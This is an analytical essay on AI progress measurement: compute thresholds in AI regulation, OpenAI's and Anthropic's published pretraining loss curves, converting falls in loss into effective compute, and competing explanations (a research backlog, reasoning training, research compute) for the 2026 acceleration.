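Both laws allow for changes. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold without a new law, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, and it can also designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The same paper suggests testing models for known abilities to decide where to set a compute threshold, but it opposes using such tests as the main trigger because they could miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

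Lowering the threshold works only while regulators can still find the training runs. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous models may eventually take so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters, or even on a single consumer chip. A chip that sustains $10^{14}$ FLOP per second performs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in a year. The compute needed to train a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would fall to that level in a little over seven years if it fell threefold a year, three and a half years if it fell tenfold, and two years if it fell sixtyfold. The decline would take longer if the most important methods save less compute in small training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

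## What the AI companies' own loss curves show

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve on December 4. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to agree on limits for loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models better. The data are also useful for checking outside estimates of software progress, which mostly depend on public benchmarks and rough guesses about compute.

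### What loss measures and what it misses

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 nats per token is therefore 1.31 bits per token.

Loss on private text avoids several problems with benchmarks. OpenAI measures it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, reports that the team behind GPT-4.5 preferred this kind of measure because models trained on much of the internet had often seen public test questions, or close copies of them. Loss also has no maximum score where good models bunch together. And a model can't lower its loss by using extra inference compute to reason for longer.

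Pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve without a drop in loss. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its base model, the version before any later training. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress wouldn't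 show up in a loss curve. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models.

Even for pretraining alone, a curve of loss over time doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better use of it. Suppose two companies both lower their loss from 0.91 to 0.80 in a year. One keeps its old methods and uses 13 times as much compute, the increase implied by the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues. The other gets there with the same compute as before, using methods that are 13 times as efficient. Their charts would look identical. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data but wished for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would show how much extra compute contributed.

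### Converting a fall in loss into compute

With an assumed scaling curve, we can at least calculate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new loss. If loss follows $L = E + aC^{-p}$, where $E$ is the floor that no model can go below, a fall from $L_1$ to $L_2$ is equivalent to multiplying compute by

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/p}.$$

This ratio is the growth in effective compute, so it combines extra FLOPs with better methods.

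The result depends heavily on $E$ and $p$, and OpenAI hasn't published either for its code. The table below converts a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 using two exponents given earlier, 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers.

| Assumed floor $E$ | Multiple of compute, $p = 0.154$ | Multiple of compute, $p = 0.093$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 6.9× |
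| 0.3 | 6.3× | 21× |
| 0.5 | 19× | 130× |
| 0.6 | 73× | 1,200× |

The same fall in loss could be equivalent to using 3 times as much compute or 1,200 times as much, depending on the floor. This is because each further improvement takes more compute as a model gets closer to the floor. OpenAI expects its models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor is presumably lower, but this doesn't rule out any of the rows.

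Even if we knew which row was right, we wouldn't know how much of the multiple came from compute and how much from better methods. If the multiple is 19 and OpenAI used 19 times as much compute, its methods didn't improve. If it used only twice as much compute, its methods became 9.5 times as efficient.

### OpenAI's flat years and sudden fall

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's losses have now fallen below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

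In their METR analysis with Cunningham, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the published models, leaving out one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

The slow rate is partly an average of one early jump and a long plateau. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, about as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone.

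On the curve with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.154, the two rates correspond to effective compute growing about 1.4-fold a year before the break and 22-fold a year after it. If compute grew fourfold and methods improved threefold each year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year, which matches neither rate.

The plateau in loss is equally compatible with rapid progress in efficiency and falling compute per pretraining run, or with slow progress and steady compute. If pretraining methods had become three times as efficient each year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss in late 2025 with about a twentieth of the compute. It may have done something like this, since a smaller model with the same loss is cheaper to run and OpenAI was getting large improvements from reasoning training in those years.

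A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may also have hidden some improvement. GPT-4o uses a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. That difference is larger than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The tokenizer change can't easily explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

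Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact for another reason: recent models have had more training on code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that could still improve pretraining. If a company doubled this share, its loss on code would probably fall faster than its loss on novels, with no gain in general efficiency.

Ivanov has some evidence against this. He measured the loss of his open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text hardly affected his result. But he was comparing models from several companies, and his result doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted toward code in early 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. This is probably a minor problem for the trend, since every model is tested on the same text and a lucky or unlucky sample would affect them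 all similarly.

### Two years of research arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information about OpenAI already explains most of the fall. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, it is also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary research in one go and then quickly increase the size of its runs, because it had accumulated far more chips than its pretraining had been using.

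The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 was five or six months, by gw's estimate. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was enough time for one or more larger runs, particularly if they overlapped.

The size of the fall is also consistent with an unchanged underlying rate of research progress, at least on the middle curve in the table. On that curve, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using 19 times as much compute. Two years of threefold improvements contribute a factor of 9, so OpenAI would have needed only about twice as much actual compute to make up the rest. With a floor of 0.6, it would have needed eight times as much, which is still possible for a company whose total computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years.

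gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticizes METR for omitting it. That seems right as a starting point. Someone who thinks AI systems suddenly made pretraining research much faster should be able to show a fall larger than a backlog would produce, and nobody outside OpenAI can do this without knowing the compute behind each model.

The two explanations also lead to different expectations for 2027. On gw's account, the loss should soon fall more slowly because the backlog will run out. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. Lorica reports that he also thinks AI would contribute to them.

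### Why capability scores show no matching break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index began rising faster in early 2026. We might expect both to have done so if pretraining had suddenly begun to improve seven times as fast.

In a note on December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about the note, they propose that models differ both in how well they predict one token, which loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Both indices let models write at length, so improving either ability can raise the scores. Under this explanation, the balance between the two abilities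 has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

On this view, scores rose during the plateau because models learned to reason, and kept rising in 2026 because pretraining improved. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is a clear example of the gains from reasoning. An index that combines gains from reasoning and pretraining can rise in a fairly straight line even if each came in bursts.

Another result fits this explanation. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Models had less room there to benefit from extra tokens and repeated attempts, and progress stayed on a single straight line. Another possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement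 learning at tasks with such tight limits.

The METR explanation requires some luck, because gains from reasoning have to slow at about the time gains from pretraining speed up. The timing is less of a coincidence if companies move people and chips to whichever kind of training is giving better returns. The note is a hypothesis that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports, and it doesn't give the amount of compute used for either kind of training.

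### Anthropic's curve and the overestimates of its compute

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve that has no long plateau. In an update to its November analysis, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so nobody can tell from these curves which has the better pretraining.

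The contrast somewhat supports gw's explanation, because a problem specific to OpenAI's pretraining would sharply bend only OpenAI's curve. A general discovery, or help from AI systems that both companies had, would probably have caused a similar break at Anthropic.

Kaplan agrees that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index but almost no change in loss. Two of his other claims matter more for estimates of efficiency: algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

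The first claim is important evidence because Kaplan can see the real compute figures, but it is less precise than it sounds because he doesn't give a yearly rate.

An example of the second is Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about the size of AI models, had put the series' initial training at $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, using 8-bit numbers on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. After Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, he halved the number of chips and assumed 16-bit numbers, which H100s process half as fast. Together, these changes cut the estimate to about a quarter of its earlier value.

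Errors like this can bias outside estimates of efficiency in either direction. What matters is which models the analysts get wrong.

Suppose they overestimate recent models more than old ones, so that their figure for compute is $\hat{C} = C e^{rt}$, with the error growing at rate $r$ a year. If the true compute for a fixed score falls by a factor $f$ each year, they will report

$$\hat{f} = f e^{-r}.$$

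If an analyst had the right compute figures for 2023 models but overestimated those for 2026 models fourfold, the error would grow 1.59-fold a year. A reported sixfold annual fall in the compute needed would then really be a 9.5-fold fall, and the analyst would underestimate how much better methods had helped.

Now suppose the error depends on size instead of date. If analysts estimate a twentyfold difference in compute whenever the true difference is tenfold, then $\hat{C} \propto C^{1.3}$. They would overestimate every difference in compute, including the one between an old model and the smaller one that matches it. They would therefore report a true fall of $f$ as $f^{1.3}$, so a sixfold fall would look tenfold.

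The first kind of error seems more likely for Anthropic, because OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training data in 2020, while outsiders have to guess the compute behind most recent closed models. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate also takes its slope from Meta's Llama models, whose compute is public, so it avoids much of the second error. Kaplan's statement is therefore a reason to raise that estimate somewhat. How much depends on what share of the models in the data are Claude models or others misjudged in the same way.

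Some of the points on the loss curves may also come from the same pretraining run. Nesov thinks both companies continue to pretrain existing models and release the results as new versions. Loss then falls because the model has trained on more text, using more compute, possibly without any change in method. He also guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 roughly tripled effective compute at Anthropic, a much smaller gain than the steepest readings of OpenAI's curve suggest.

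### How much credit research compute deserves

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt reported that the company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different models, but they make it hard to treat DeepMind as a clear case of progress from compute alone.

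METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speedup is 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers.

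*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

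*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's scores began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be a delayed version of OpenAI's, with large-scale reinforcement learning causing both. If so, most of the improvement would have come from a change in training, and neither more pretraining compute nor AI researchers would be needed to explain it.

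Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's speedup but disputes the 80%. METR ruled out the compute used to train models as the cause, but companies also need compute to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive, they have $K$ times as many ideas to test, and it makes sense for the company to give them $K$ times as much compute. Progress then speeds up by a factor of $K$. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labor and 45% from compute. By that split, only 44 percentage points of METR's 80% would come directly from AI.

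The exact split assumes that Anthropic increased research compute as fast as productivity. If it increased compute by a factor of only $\sqrt{K}$, because chips were scarce or its customers needed them, AI's direct share would rise to about 57%. One could also credit AI with the whole 80%, on the grounds that the extra compute was worth using only because AI had produced more ideas to test.

By You's estimate, compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent \$433 million in 2023. Part of the spending pays for serving users, but a large increase in research compute is plausible.

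Tadepalli's argument makes it harder to divide progress into compute and efficiency. When a company uses more compute on experiments and discovers a better method, its final training run takes fewer FLOPs. Analysts record an efficiency gain but don't count the compute used in the experiments. Kaplan credits algorithms with most recent progress, but he also thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if much of the compute goes into finding better algorithms.

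### Architecture in these accounts

None of these claims is specifically about architecture. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves show the result of everything in pretraining. Brockman's two years of research could include new architectures, but also better data, optimizers or ways to keep large runs stable. Reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist emphasizes, can improve a model without changing its architecture. METR and Tadepalli are asking what made research faster, regardless of what the researchers discovered.

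Kaplan's claim comes closest to addressing architecture, which is part of algorithmic progress. If he is right, there is more improvement for better methods to explain than public compute figures suggest, and some of it could come from architecture. But his claim gives no reason to think architecture's share is larger than in Patel and Han's experiment, where newer data saved more compute than newer recipes.

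Plotting loss against FLOPs, as Raschka suggests, would separate compute from methods but wouldn't isolate architecture. To isolate it, a company would have to train an old architecture and a new one on the same data, with the same optimizer and at several compute budgets, and publish both scaling curves. AI companies need these comparisons to choose the design of their next large model, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably already have much of the evidence. Kaplan's and Pachocki's posts suggest that the companies are becoming more willing to share such data, although a chart of exactly how much compute each design saves would help competitors far more than a list of losses by release date.
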